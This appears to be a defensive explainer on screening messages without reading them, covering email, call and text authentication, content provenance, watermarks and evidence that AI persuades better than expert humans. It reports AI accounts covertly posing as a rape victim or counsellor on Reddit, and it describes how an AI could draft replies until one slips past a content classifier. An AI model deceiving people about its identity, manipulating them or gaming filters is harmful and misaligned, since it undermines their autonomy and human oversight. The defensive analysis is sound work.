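# Content-independent defenses against AI persuasion: provenance, identity checks and rate limits

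## What screening without reading the message means

Content-independent screening means deciding whether to deliver, delay or label a message based on facts about its sender, origin and volume, not its content. Spam filters have worked partly this way for decades. For example, a mail server can reject an email with a forged return address regardless of its subject. The method is now also useful against AI persuasion, because some AI systems argue well enough to change people's minds in conversation, and improving their arguments doesn't help messages pass a check that ignores content.

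An official in a transport ministry will choose between two signalling contracts next week, and a stranger sends her a message about them. It is long, courteous and well argued, and may well change her mind if she reads it. A filter must deliver the message, hold it for a while or label it, without using its text. The filter can use four facts: the message did come from the domain in its address line, the attached report carries no record of where it was made, nothing shows that a real person is behind the account, and the account has written to eleven other people since the morning.

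The example is invented, but its elements are common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, reprints a phishing email that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-generated profile of its target. The email opens by mentioning the recipient's recent paper, proposes a joint project, and gives a link and a deadline. Little in its wording would make a busy reader suspicious.

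### The rule and what follows from it

The filter's rule fits on one line:

D = f(sender, origin, personhood, volume), or D = f(s, o, h, v) for short.

The decision D, which is to deliver, delay or label a message, depends on four inputs and not on the message's text, m. The input s is the result of sender authentication, which checks whether a message came from the domain, number or account it names. Provenance, o, is a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The input h records whether the account belongs to a real person, which a personhood credential can show without revealing who that person is. Finally, v is the number of messages the sender has sent or new contacts the sender has made, which a rate limit caps.

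Suppose the same account sends two messages on the same afternoon, with the same four values. One is a clumsy plea and the other is an excellent case for a signalling contract. Since f has the same inputs both times, it returns the same D. Rewriting m cannot change the decision, so skill in argument gives a sender no direct advantage against the filter. Skill matters only after delivery, when better writing raises the persuasion rate p, the share of delivered messages that persuade their readers. If the filter lets N messages through, the expected number of people persuaded is N × p.

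It is hard to keep the text out of such a filter entirely. A cryptographic signature covers the text, so the program that verifies it has to process the text. This does no harm, because the result is the same for any words the key's holder chose to sign. Sender reputation is a bigger problem. A mail system may score an account by whether recipients replied to its earlier messages or reported them as spam, and those reactions depend on what the messages said. A persuasive writer gets replies and few complaints, which raises the score, and f then uses the score as if it described only the sender. A filter that has to hold against good arguments should leave such scores out or give them very little weight.

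The larger weakness is that people control the inputs. An employee has the password to the account that passes authentication. Somebody at an issuing office decides who gets a personhood credential. The recipient can add a stranger to her trusted senders or continue the conversation on a private phone where no filter runs, and an administrator can change f itself. Any of these people can be persuaded. Today's text has no effect on today's decision, but today's values of s, o, h and v depend partly on choices people made after reading earlier messages. The filter closes the direct path from argument to delivery but leaves open an indirect one through human choices. The indirect path is usually slower, and it needs somebody to act, which gives a defender something to constrain and to look for. The hardest case is a recruited intermediary, a real person who, knowingly or not, carries a persuader's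 influence to others in their own name, because every input is then genuine.

Filters that read the message have a different weakness. Their rule includes m, so whoever writes m can revise it until the filter's decision changes. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists, among AI's possible advantages over human persuaders, the ability to draft many candidate replies and pick the most persuasive. A system could use the same procedure to pick a draft that a classifier lets through. Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring for manipulative output also requires a definition of manipulation, and researchers disagree about where manipulation ends and legitimate influence begins. A text filter can still stop a fraudulent request from a genuine account, which a rule of the form f(s, o, h, v) will let through, but a more capable writer may fool the filter.

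### Actors, behaviour and content

Investigators of influence operations were acting on evidence other than a message's text well before chatbots became persuasive. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, divided online disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. Manipulative actors take part knowingly and hide their identity and aims. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, from bot armies to paid engagement, that let a few actors look like many. Harmful content is the posts themselves, and François includes deepfakes in this category.

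François's example of a decision based on behaviour is Facebook's removal of 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019. Facebook said it acted on "behavior, not the content they posted", because the people involved had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in the material, but Facebook had not needed to judge that content. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the working group that published her paper wanted policy makers to concentrate on bad actors and deceptive behaviour and to avoid decisions based on content, since much of what people call fake news may be protected speech.

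The four checks do not line up neatly with the three parts.

| Input to the rule | What it establishes | Part of the division it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | The message came from the domain, number or account it names | Actors, in part: it identifies an account, not a motive |
| Provenance | Where a file came from and how it was changed | Content, through its history and without judging its claims |
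| Personhood | A real person stands behind the account | Behaviour, above all the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many |
| Volume | How many messages or new contacts the account has made | Behaviour |

Volume fits least well, because a sender can reach many people without deceiving anyone about their identity. Later writers made it a separate category. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed distribution as a fourth letter, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* extended the list to actors, behaviour, content, degree and effect.

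No check in the table establishes intent, which is what makes an actor manipulative in François's sense, and none catches a false claim that a real person makes from their own account in a modest number of messages. Evidence about actors also comes late. In September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread false news of a chemical disaster in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the hoax, but it became clear only later that the accounts were coordinated. François reports that platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg, had run them. She adds that platforms see far more of actors and behaviour than anyone outside. A ministry that screens its own mail sees only the sender's activity that involves the ministry.

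A filter that demands proof of identity from every stranger will also exclude some honest people. Anonymity and pseudonymity protect vulnerable people who have something to say, and François doubts that banning either would do much to stop well-funded operations.

### How persuasive AI is now

How much this matters depends on how large p is. The most direct test against skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The effects below are shifts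 relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by a four-round tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

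The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

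When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, leaving it as persuasive as a coached champion. Without the limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across conditions that number closely predicted persuasion. Accuracy did not seem to matter to the audience. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with the audience's feeling that the partner had made things up (r = 0.05). Most of the AI's measured advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of information rather than greater rhetorical skill, and a limit that ignores the content of the argument can remove it.

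The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The AI raised giving by 21.3 pence over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to larger ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the stakes were low.

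The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 before these results, was more cautious. Bengio and colleagues concluded that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans and can match experts in writing static text. The comparison with experts in live conversation has since moved in AI's favour. The report's other judgement, that evidence of effects outside the laboratory remains limited, has held up better. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people shared the output widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that winning people's attention is harder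 than persuading them once you have it.

Linch goes further and rates present AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. He gives his impression of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. He also cites a case that counts against this estimate. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the accounts did better than 98% of real users. Some of them posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The ranking doesn't show how much of their success came from argument and how much from invented identities.

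The results above are measurements, but a superhuman persuader, an AI system that changes people's beliefs or actions more reliably than the best human persuaders, is mostly hypothetical. Nobody has shown an AI that outdoes the best diplomats or politicians at their own work, which is roughly where Linch sets the bar for the term. One could say that the AI in these experiments already qualifies, since none of 318 estimates for individual humans came out above it, but the experiments tested only text exchanges between strangers, with paid volunteers, for about a quarter of an hour. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, and these experiments do not settle whether he was right.

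A defender can plan for the supposed case without believing in it, by setting p to 1. The direct protection of D = f(s, o, h, v) is unchanged, because the rule does not depend on p. But the better the persuader, the less a defender can rely on the people who hold the inputs to refuse.

### A large public and a few decision-makers

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers must always assess. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes a definition that refers to targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The checks do not protect these two groups equally.

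To persuade a large public, a persuader has to reach many people. The number persuaded is N × p, where N is the number of people reached and p is the share of them persuaded. Since p cannot exceed 1, a filter that limits N also limits the number persuaded, however good the arguments are. Reaching people also costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 when the cost of reaching people is included, which is only somewhat cheaper than the $100 it costs by traditional campaigning. The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that wants a lasting change in opinion may therefore have to contact the same people repeatedly,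 and each contact adds to the volume a filter can count.

The official in the transport ministry is the other case. If she receives k messages and each has an independent chance p of changing her mind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a single message that chance is p, and a rate limit that still lets a stranger write to her once cannot lower it. She also decides next week, so she can't count on the message's effect fading first. Her protection has to come mainly from the checks on sender, origin and personhood, and perhaps from a delay long enough for someone to call the supposed author. She can also tolerate fewer legitimate messages being blocked by mistake, since hearing from strangers is part of her job.

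There is little evidence on people in her position. Hackenburg and colleagues studied online survey participants. The closest experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate is a small one on sabotage, in which 108 people worked on realistic scenarios with 40,000-word documents. The AI's influence raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The experiment had no human persuader for comparison, and its participants were playing for $30. Still, it suggests that the shift of about 13 points that AI achieves on policy opinions is a poor guide to how it might affect one person with a decision to make.

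## Checking who sent a message

Sender authentication supplies s, the first input to the filter's rule. The other checks depend on it because a cap on how many people a sender may contact does little if the sender can use a new name for every message. The method depends on the channel. An email server can verify a cryptographic signature itself. A phone company has to trust the company where the call began, and a text network looks up the sender's name in a register. In a live conversation, the participants have to do the checking.

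### Email: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Suppose the message to the transport official claims to come from a company that is bidding for the signalling contract and owns the domain northsignal.example. Three protocols test that claim. SPF and DKIM each tie a message to a domain, and DMARC checks that this domain matches the one the reader sees.

Before it sends any mail, the company publishes two records in the domain name system, the public directory that computers use to look up domains. One is a Sender Policy Framework (SPF) record, which, according to Webex's *New Gmail and Yahoo sending requirements*, lists the IP addresses that may send the domain's mail. The other holds a public key for DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The company's mail server computes a short digest of the message body, uses the matching private key to sign the digest and header lines such as the sender's address, and attaches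 the signature to the message.

The ministry's server then takes four steps.

1. It notes which IP address is delivering the message, and the return address given during the connection, which readers rarely see. It fetches the SPF record for that return address's domain. If the IP address is on the list, SPF passes for that domain.
2. It finds the signing domain in the DKIM signature, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. If any signed part has changed on the way, DKIM fails.
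3. It takes the domain from the From line, which is the address the official sees. Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), the message passes if SPF or DKIM passed for a matching domain. In strict mode the two must be identical. In relaxed mode they need only belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail.northsignal.example would match.
4. If the message fails, the server looks up what the domain's owner has asked for: "none" (no special treatment), "quarantine" (usually the spam folder) or "reject".

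Without the third step, a stranger could pass SPF for their own domain while writing the company's address in the From line. The fourth step is a request from the domain owner. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2025), the last draft of the current standard, lets the receiver ignore that request and use the result as one input among several. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the final text in May 2026, moving DMARC onto its standards track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

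The steps give these results for five messages that all seem to come from the company:

| What happened | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sent the message | Passes for the company | Passes for the company | Pass |
| A stranger put the company's address in the From line | Passes for the stranger's domain | No company signature | Fail |
| The official's old address forwarded a genuine message unchanged | Fails, because the forwarder's IP address is not on the list | Passes for the company | Pass |
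| A mailing list added a footer to a genuine message | Passes for the list's domain | Fails, because the body has changed | Fail |
| A stranger registered north-signal.example and sent from it | Passes for the new domain | Passes for the new domain | Pass |

The largest push for adoption came from Google. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, since February 2024 anyone who has sent about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day must use both SPF and DKIM, match at least one of them to the From line, and publish a DMARC policy, which may be "none". In November 2025 Google began to enforce these rules more strictly, including with temporary and permanent rejections. The rules don't cover mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, which are for organisations, so a ministry that uses Workspace has to set its own. They also don't apply to low-volume senders, such as a stranger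 who writes to twelve people.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats, from a Forbes article, results that Google released in October 2024. Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion over the year so far, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells DMARC services, but the figures are Google's. An earlier, looser rule required mail to Gmail to carry some form of authentication, and it had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

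All these numbers count senders who adopted the scheme, so a fraudster who registers a domain and signs every message improves them. Google's closest figure on harm, from *Email scams surge over the holiday*, is that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits the security features it launched over that year as a group, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from authentication.

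### Calls: STIR/SHAKEN

Caller ID was designed without a check on the number, so a caller with the right equipment could display almost any number. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of standards for signing calls, adds evidence that helps phone companies check the number. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks, with some exemptions.

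FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from May 2026, describes the sequence. The company that puts a call onto the network creates a token with the caller's number and a grade, signs it, and sends it along with the call. The company at the other end fetches the public key, verifies the signature and can use the grade when it decides whether to block or label the call. The grade, or attestation level, states what the first company knows:

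| Level | Knows who its customer is | Has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

The signature proves which company made the statement and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the statement is true. Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 calls that carried an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice and displayed a number the caller had no right to use. Lingo had relied on a general assurance from its customer about the numbers the customer would use. The FCC now proposes to rule that such an assurance is not enough.

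Wrong grades are common. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed numbers belonging to 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. The FCC also cites data from Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call analysis company, about calls from invalid numbers, which nobody has the right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers graded about 8% of such calls A, and smaller carriers graded 57% A.

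TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes the newest figures on how many calls arrive signed. It counts calls that reach hundreds of phone companies among its customers. In August 2026, 54.8% of those calls arrived signed, the highest share it has recorded (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). The share was 38.0% in September 2025, the lowest in 18 months (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025).

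The grades carry some information. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. A C-level call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level one, but more than nine in ten C-level calls were not robocalls. A C grade may justify a label or extra caution, but not blocking the call. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, so a defender should record who signed a call as well as its grade.

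INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two telecoms trade groups, told the FCC that illegal robocalls "remain persistently high" despite widespread deployment of caller ID signing. They also noted that the FCC decided in 2022 to judge the scheme by how well it authenticates caller ID. That is a fair test of the technology, but a good result would not show that fraud has fallen.

### Texts: registers of sender names

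A text message can display a name instead of a number. If networks accept any name the sender supplies, a forged text can appear in the same thread as a bank's genuine ones. A register prevents this by listing which organisations may use each name.

Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started a pilot in August 2021 and brought the full register forward to March 2022 after a surge in text scams. Registration was voluntary at first. Networks blocked texts that misused a registered name but let texts from unregistered names through. By August 2022, more than 120 organisations had joined (IMDA, 2022).

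Registration then became compulsory. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023* (2022) explains that an organisation must register its names and send its texts only through companies that IMDA has licensed to pass them on. A text sent under an unregistered name still arrives, but the phone shows "Likely-SCAM" as the sender. Smart Nation Singapore's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*, a government page, compares the label to a spam bin. By January 2023, more than 1,200 organisations had registered over 2,600 names, according to Mothership (2023).

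IMDA reported that scams through text messages fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Unlike Google's figures, this one counts scams, but it is still weak evidence that the register works. The period starts during the surge that led IMDA to act, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, and there is no comparison group. It also ends before registration became compulsory and the "Likely-SCAM" label was introduced, so the figure cannot show the effect of either.

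The register covers only names, so it does not affect scammers who text from an ordinary phone number or move to a messaging app.

### Live calls and video

A familiar voice used to be decent evidence of who was calling, but software can now imitate a voice from a recording and put someone else's face on a live video call. Neither a familiar voice nor a familiar face should now count as proof of identity. Three other checks work however good the imitation is.

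**Calling back.** The official hangs up and calls the person on a number she already had. A faked caller ID changes what her phone displays on an incoming call, but not where her own call goes. If the supposed caller answers and remembers the conversation, she knows that whoever controls that number vouches for it. The number must come from an earlier record, such as the contract file, and never from the message or the caller. The check fails if someone has redirected the number or moved it to another SIM card. A sudden loss of service on the real owner's phone is one sign of this, and the official can check independently through a second known route, such as the switchboard.

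**A secret agreed in advance.** Two colleagues agree on a secret word when they meet, and either can ask for it later. If they pick it at random from a list of 2,000 words, an impostor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it on the first try. A shared memory, such as the restaurant where they last had lunch, is much weaker because somebody may have posted about it. A correct answer shows only that the speaker knows the word, and anyone who overhears it can use it, so the pair should replace it after each use. The most common failure is probably that the caller gives an excuse for not knowing the word and the listener accepts it. A fixed rule against making any decision without the word takes that choice away from the listener.

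A **passkey** is a private key that stays on a person's device or in their password manager and is unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN. During the call, the ministry's system sends a request to the device that the real colleague registered earlier. The device signs a fresh random number, and the system verifies the signature. An impostor who has only the colleague's voice can't produce the signature, and replaying an earlier one fails because the number is new each time. A valid signature shows that someone who can unlock the registered device approved the request, but not that this person is the caller. To connect the two, the request can display the exact action being approved and a short code for the caller to read aloud.

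A persuader can try to talk the real colleague into approving. Even then, the check works as designed, and the persuader has to involve a second person who can refuse or raise the alarm.

### How the checks go wrong, and how it shows

The last message in the email table is the most important failure for a defender because it passes every check. Whoever registers north-signal.example controls the domain and can validly sign its mail. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address visually similar domains or misuse of the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address.

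The ministry can use its own records to help identify a lookalike domain. It may have exchanged 400 messages with northsignal.example and none with north-signal.example. The new domain may be nine days old, and its name differs from a regular correspondent's by one character. A content-independent filter can use all of these facts, so its record for s should read "passes for a domain first seen today" rather than just "passes". A persuader who buys a lookalike domain still has to spend time building a history with the recipient. A name register adds another obstacle because IMDA admits only bona fide organisations, whereas almost anyone can buy a domain.

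Forwarding causes the opposite error, in which a genuine message fails the check. A forwarder that leaves the text alone breaks SPF but keeps the DKIM signature intact, while a mailing list that adds a footer or changes the subject line usually breaks the signature too. These failures are easy to recognise because messages from many unrelated senders fail at the same few servers. Domain owners can also see them in the regular DMARC reports that receiving organisations send.

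Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its matching rule. A smaller organisation can list the forwarders its staff use and hold other messages that fail the rule for review instead of rejecting them. The list should include only servers that authenticate under their own identity, since anyone can claim that a message came through a mailing list.

Honest callers can also get a low grade. A business may rent its numbers from one phone company and make its calls through another. The second company knows the customer but not whether the customer has the right to use the number, so it gives the call a B. If the business bought its service from a reseller, the company that signs the call may not know the business at all. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, warned the FCC that its users' calls may get a C and that other companies may then block them.

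If the same known number arrives with a B or C week after week, and its owner confirms the calls when someone rings back, that is a sign that the caller is honest despite the low grade. The FCC is considering delegate certificates as a remedy, with which the company that assigned a number vouches for the customer's right to use it. But the FCC also cites evidence that some companies deliberately grade calls too low so that the calls pass with less scrutiny.

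Other senders never adopt the scheme, or their messages lose its protection on the way. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, and TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that eight organisations complained to the FCC about older equipment along a call's path. The gap is mostly among small companies. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* cites TNS figures showing that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, against 17.5% between smaller ones. In December 2025 the FCC still had two extensions in force for companies that had not implemented the scheme, according to its *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025).

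The FCC can also shut a phone company out by removing it from the agency's database, because other phone companies are not allowed to accept calls from a company that isn't listed. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. Removal can stop a bad company, but it doesn't help an honest one whose equipment cannot sign calls.

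A failed signature means that the evidence contradicts the sender's claimed name or was damaged in transit, while a missing signature gives no evidence either way. The DMARC standard doesn't specify how to treat the two results, so the defender has to decide. On TransNexus's figures, blocking every unsigned call would cut off about 45% of all calls. Delaying unsigned first contacts with one official who has a large decision to make would be much less disruptive. Before choosing a rule, a defender should log results for a few weeks without acting on them and count how many known, legitimate contacts each rule would have stopped.

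### Control of a name

A pass shows that the sender controls a name, or that someone vouching for the sender says so. Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass is not a judgment of the worth of a message or of the domain's owner, and does not mean that delivery is safe. The bidding company can send the official a false cost estimate from its own domain, and the signature will verify. But the official can hold the company accountable, because she knows whose estimate it is and the company will find it hard to deny having sent it.

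Passing a signature check also doesn't show that a human wrote or sent the message. Mail servers sign automatically, so a program with access to an account, or an intruder who has taken it over, gets the same signature as the owner. Proof of personhood needs a separate credential. The signature covers an attached report only from the moment of sending, so it doesn't show where the report's pictures and recordings came from. Signed media can help establish that.

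Passing email authentication does not show that two senders are independent. One owner can register three domains, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC on each, and write to an official as a rail engineer, a passengers' group and a retired inspector. All three messages will pass, so the official should not count them as three opinions until she has other evidence that they come from three different people.

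## Checking where content came from

Suppose the message to the transport official includes a photograph of a corroded signal cabinet as proof that the current equipment is unsafe. The sender's domain can pass every test even if the picture shows another railway or came from an image generator. Provenance, the input o in the filter's rule, is the file's own history. A receiver can learn that history from a signed record attached to the file or, in less detail, from a watermark hidden in the content.

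### Signed records

The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls these records content credentials. Each record, or manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). A camera or an editing program makes a manifest in four steps.

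1. It computes a hash of the file, a short digest like the one that DKIM signs in an email.
2. It writes the assertions. Two are compulsory: the hash, which ties the record to this file, and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". Others can give the time, the place or the use of AI.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. It can also add a timestamp from an outside authority, which keeps the record verifiable after the certificate expires.

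The receiver's software, called a validator, recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If the hash does not match, the file has changed since it was signed. If the authority is not on the list, the signature may still be mathematically valid, but the receiver has no reason to trust the signer.

Each later version of the file gets its own record. The editing program checks the earlier record, stores the result, and lists the earlier file as an "ingredient" of the new one. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends creating a new record only at significant events, such as an export from an editing program, so the history shows successive versions rather than each individual edit.

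As with a signed phone call, a valid signature does not make the signed statements true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so the statements are only as reliable as the person or device that signed them.

### One photograph from camera to viewer

Canon announced such a system for news organisations, to launch in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from May 2026. Reuters had tested two Canon camera models and found that they generated records reliably. A press photographer could use one of these cameras to photograph the signal cabinet.

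The camera hashes the image, records the time, place and settings, and signs the record. Canon's system issues the certificate and applies a trusted timestamp. At the agency, an editor crops and brightens the picture. When she exports it, her software checks the camera's record, lists the original as the parent of the new version, hashes that version, records the two edits and signs the new record with its own key. A newspaper sets the picture beside a map, and its software creates a third record that lists the photograph and the map as components. When the official opens the result, her validator checks the newest record and shows the chain back to the camera.

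She now has good evidence that a Canon camera took the original, and the editing software's signed statement of how it was edited afterwards. She doesn't know whose cabinet it is or whether somebody has since repaired it. Even the capture time is uncertain because, as Canon points out, it comes from the camera's internal clock. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake. Sony tries to detect such photographs with depth data. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* describes a subscription that checks whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject.

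### Valid signatures on false pictures

Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a fault found by the photographer Adam Horshack, in which the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. Horshack later obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* published the email, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes its warning that the credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

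The false pictures continued to pass validation because, as PetaPixel explains, the common validators did not check by default whether an issuer had revoked a certificate. With that check switched on, Horshack's pictures correctly failed. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025, two months after the email. In April 2026 they reported that Adobe's validator still accepted the signature on one such picture while another validator rejected it, and that neither validator showed the revocation.

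C2PA recommends that signing software fetch proof of the certificate's status and store it in the record. That proof exposes a certificate that was already revoked at signing, but it can't reflect a fault that the manufacturer discovers later. A defender therefore needs a validator that looks up the current status.

Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses in the standard. It makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy, and someone can replace the trusted timestamp without breaking the signature. It also lets camera makers leave parts of a file outside the hash so that users can remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the hash, so a record with an altered location still passed. Unaltered files can also fail. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but no longer did a year later.

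C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme, which it says allows third-party testing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on what makers report about their own products. They advise against using the records yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard in January 2026, but addressed none of their remaining concerns in version 2.4, released in April. Until those concerns are addressed, the official should treat the date and place in a valid record as unconfirmed and ask for a second source if her decision depends on either.

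### Watermarks and plain text

A signed record is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, whereas a watermark is part of the picture itself. To add one, an image generator changes pixel values slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that the sturdier methods generally survive JPEG compression and mild filtering, but that all are sensitive to geometric changes and to regeneration by another AI. A watermark also carries much less information than a signed record. It may show which company's model made the picture, but usually not who requested it or what happened to it afterwards.

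Provenance records and watermarks work best together, since records give a detailed history and watermarks are harder to lose. Both are weak for plain text. A PDF can carry a record, but the record is lost when someone pastes the text into an email, and text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. A language model can instead favour certain words as it writes, as Google's SynthID Text does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watermark uses a secret key to mark half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those words more often. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model's text has 130, that is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. If someone then rewrites half of the words, the untouched half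 still has about 65 favoured words and the new half has about 50, so the total falls to about 115. Ordinary text reaches that total about one time in 50.

Watermarks are also hard to detect in short messages, even when nobody has rewritten them. A 30-word text with 20 favoured words looks suspicious, but about one ordinary text in 20 would score at least as high. A ministry that used this threshold and received 2,000 ordinary messages of that length a day would falsely flag about 100 of them. A stronger preference for the favoured words would make detection easier but the prose stranger. The detector also works only for models whose developers added the watermark and shared a way to read it.

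### What platforms keep and display

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that most upload paths remove content credentials, as do screenshots and re-encoding. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of this, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. On 21 September 2026, they uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms and waited 24 hours for an automatic label. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin. The preprint also cites an earlier 2026 upload test by the publication Indicator, which used files from Meta, Google and OpenAI models.

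| Platform | Indicator: share labelled | Rijsbosch and colleagues: files labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Labelling seems to have improved, although the two tests used different files and both were small. TikTok and YouTube still didn't label the OpenAI files, which contained C2PA metadata, even though both platforms say they read it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone. The ones that remained were those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read, including Google's SynthID watermark. Only TikTok consistently added a new signal to the file along with its label.

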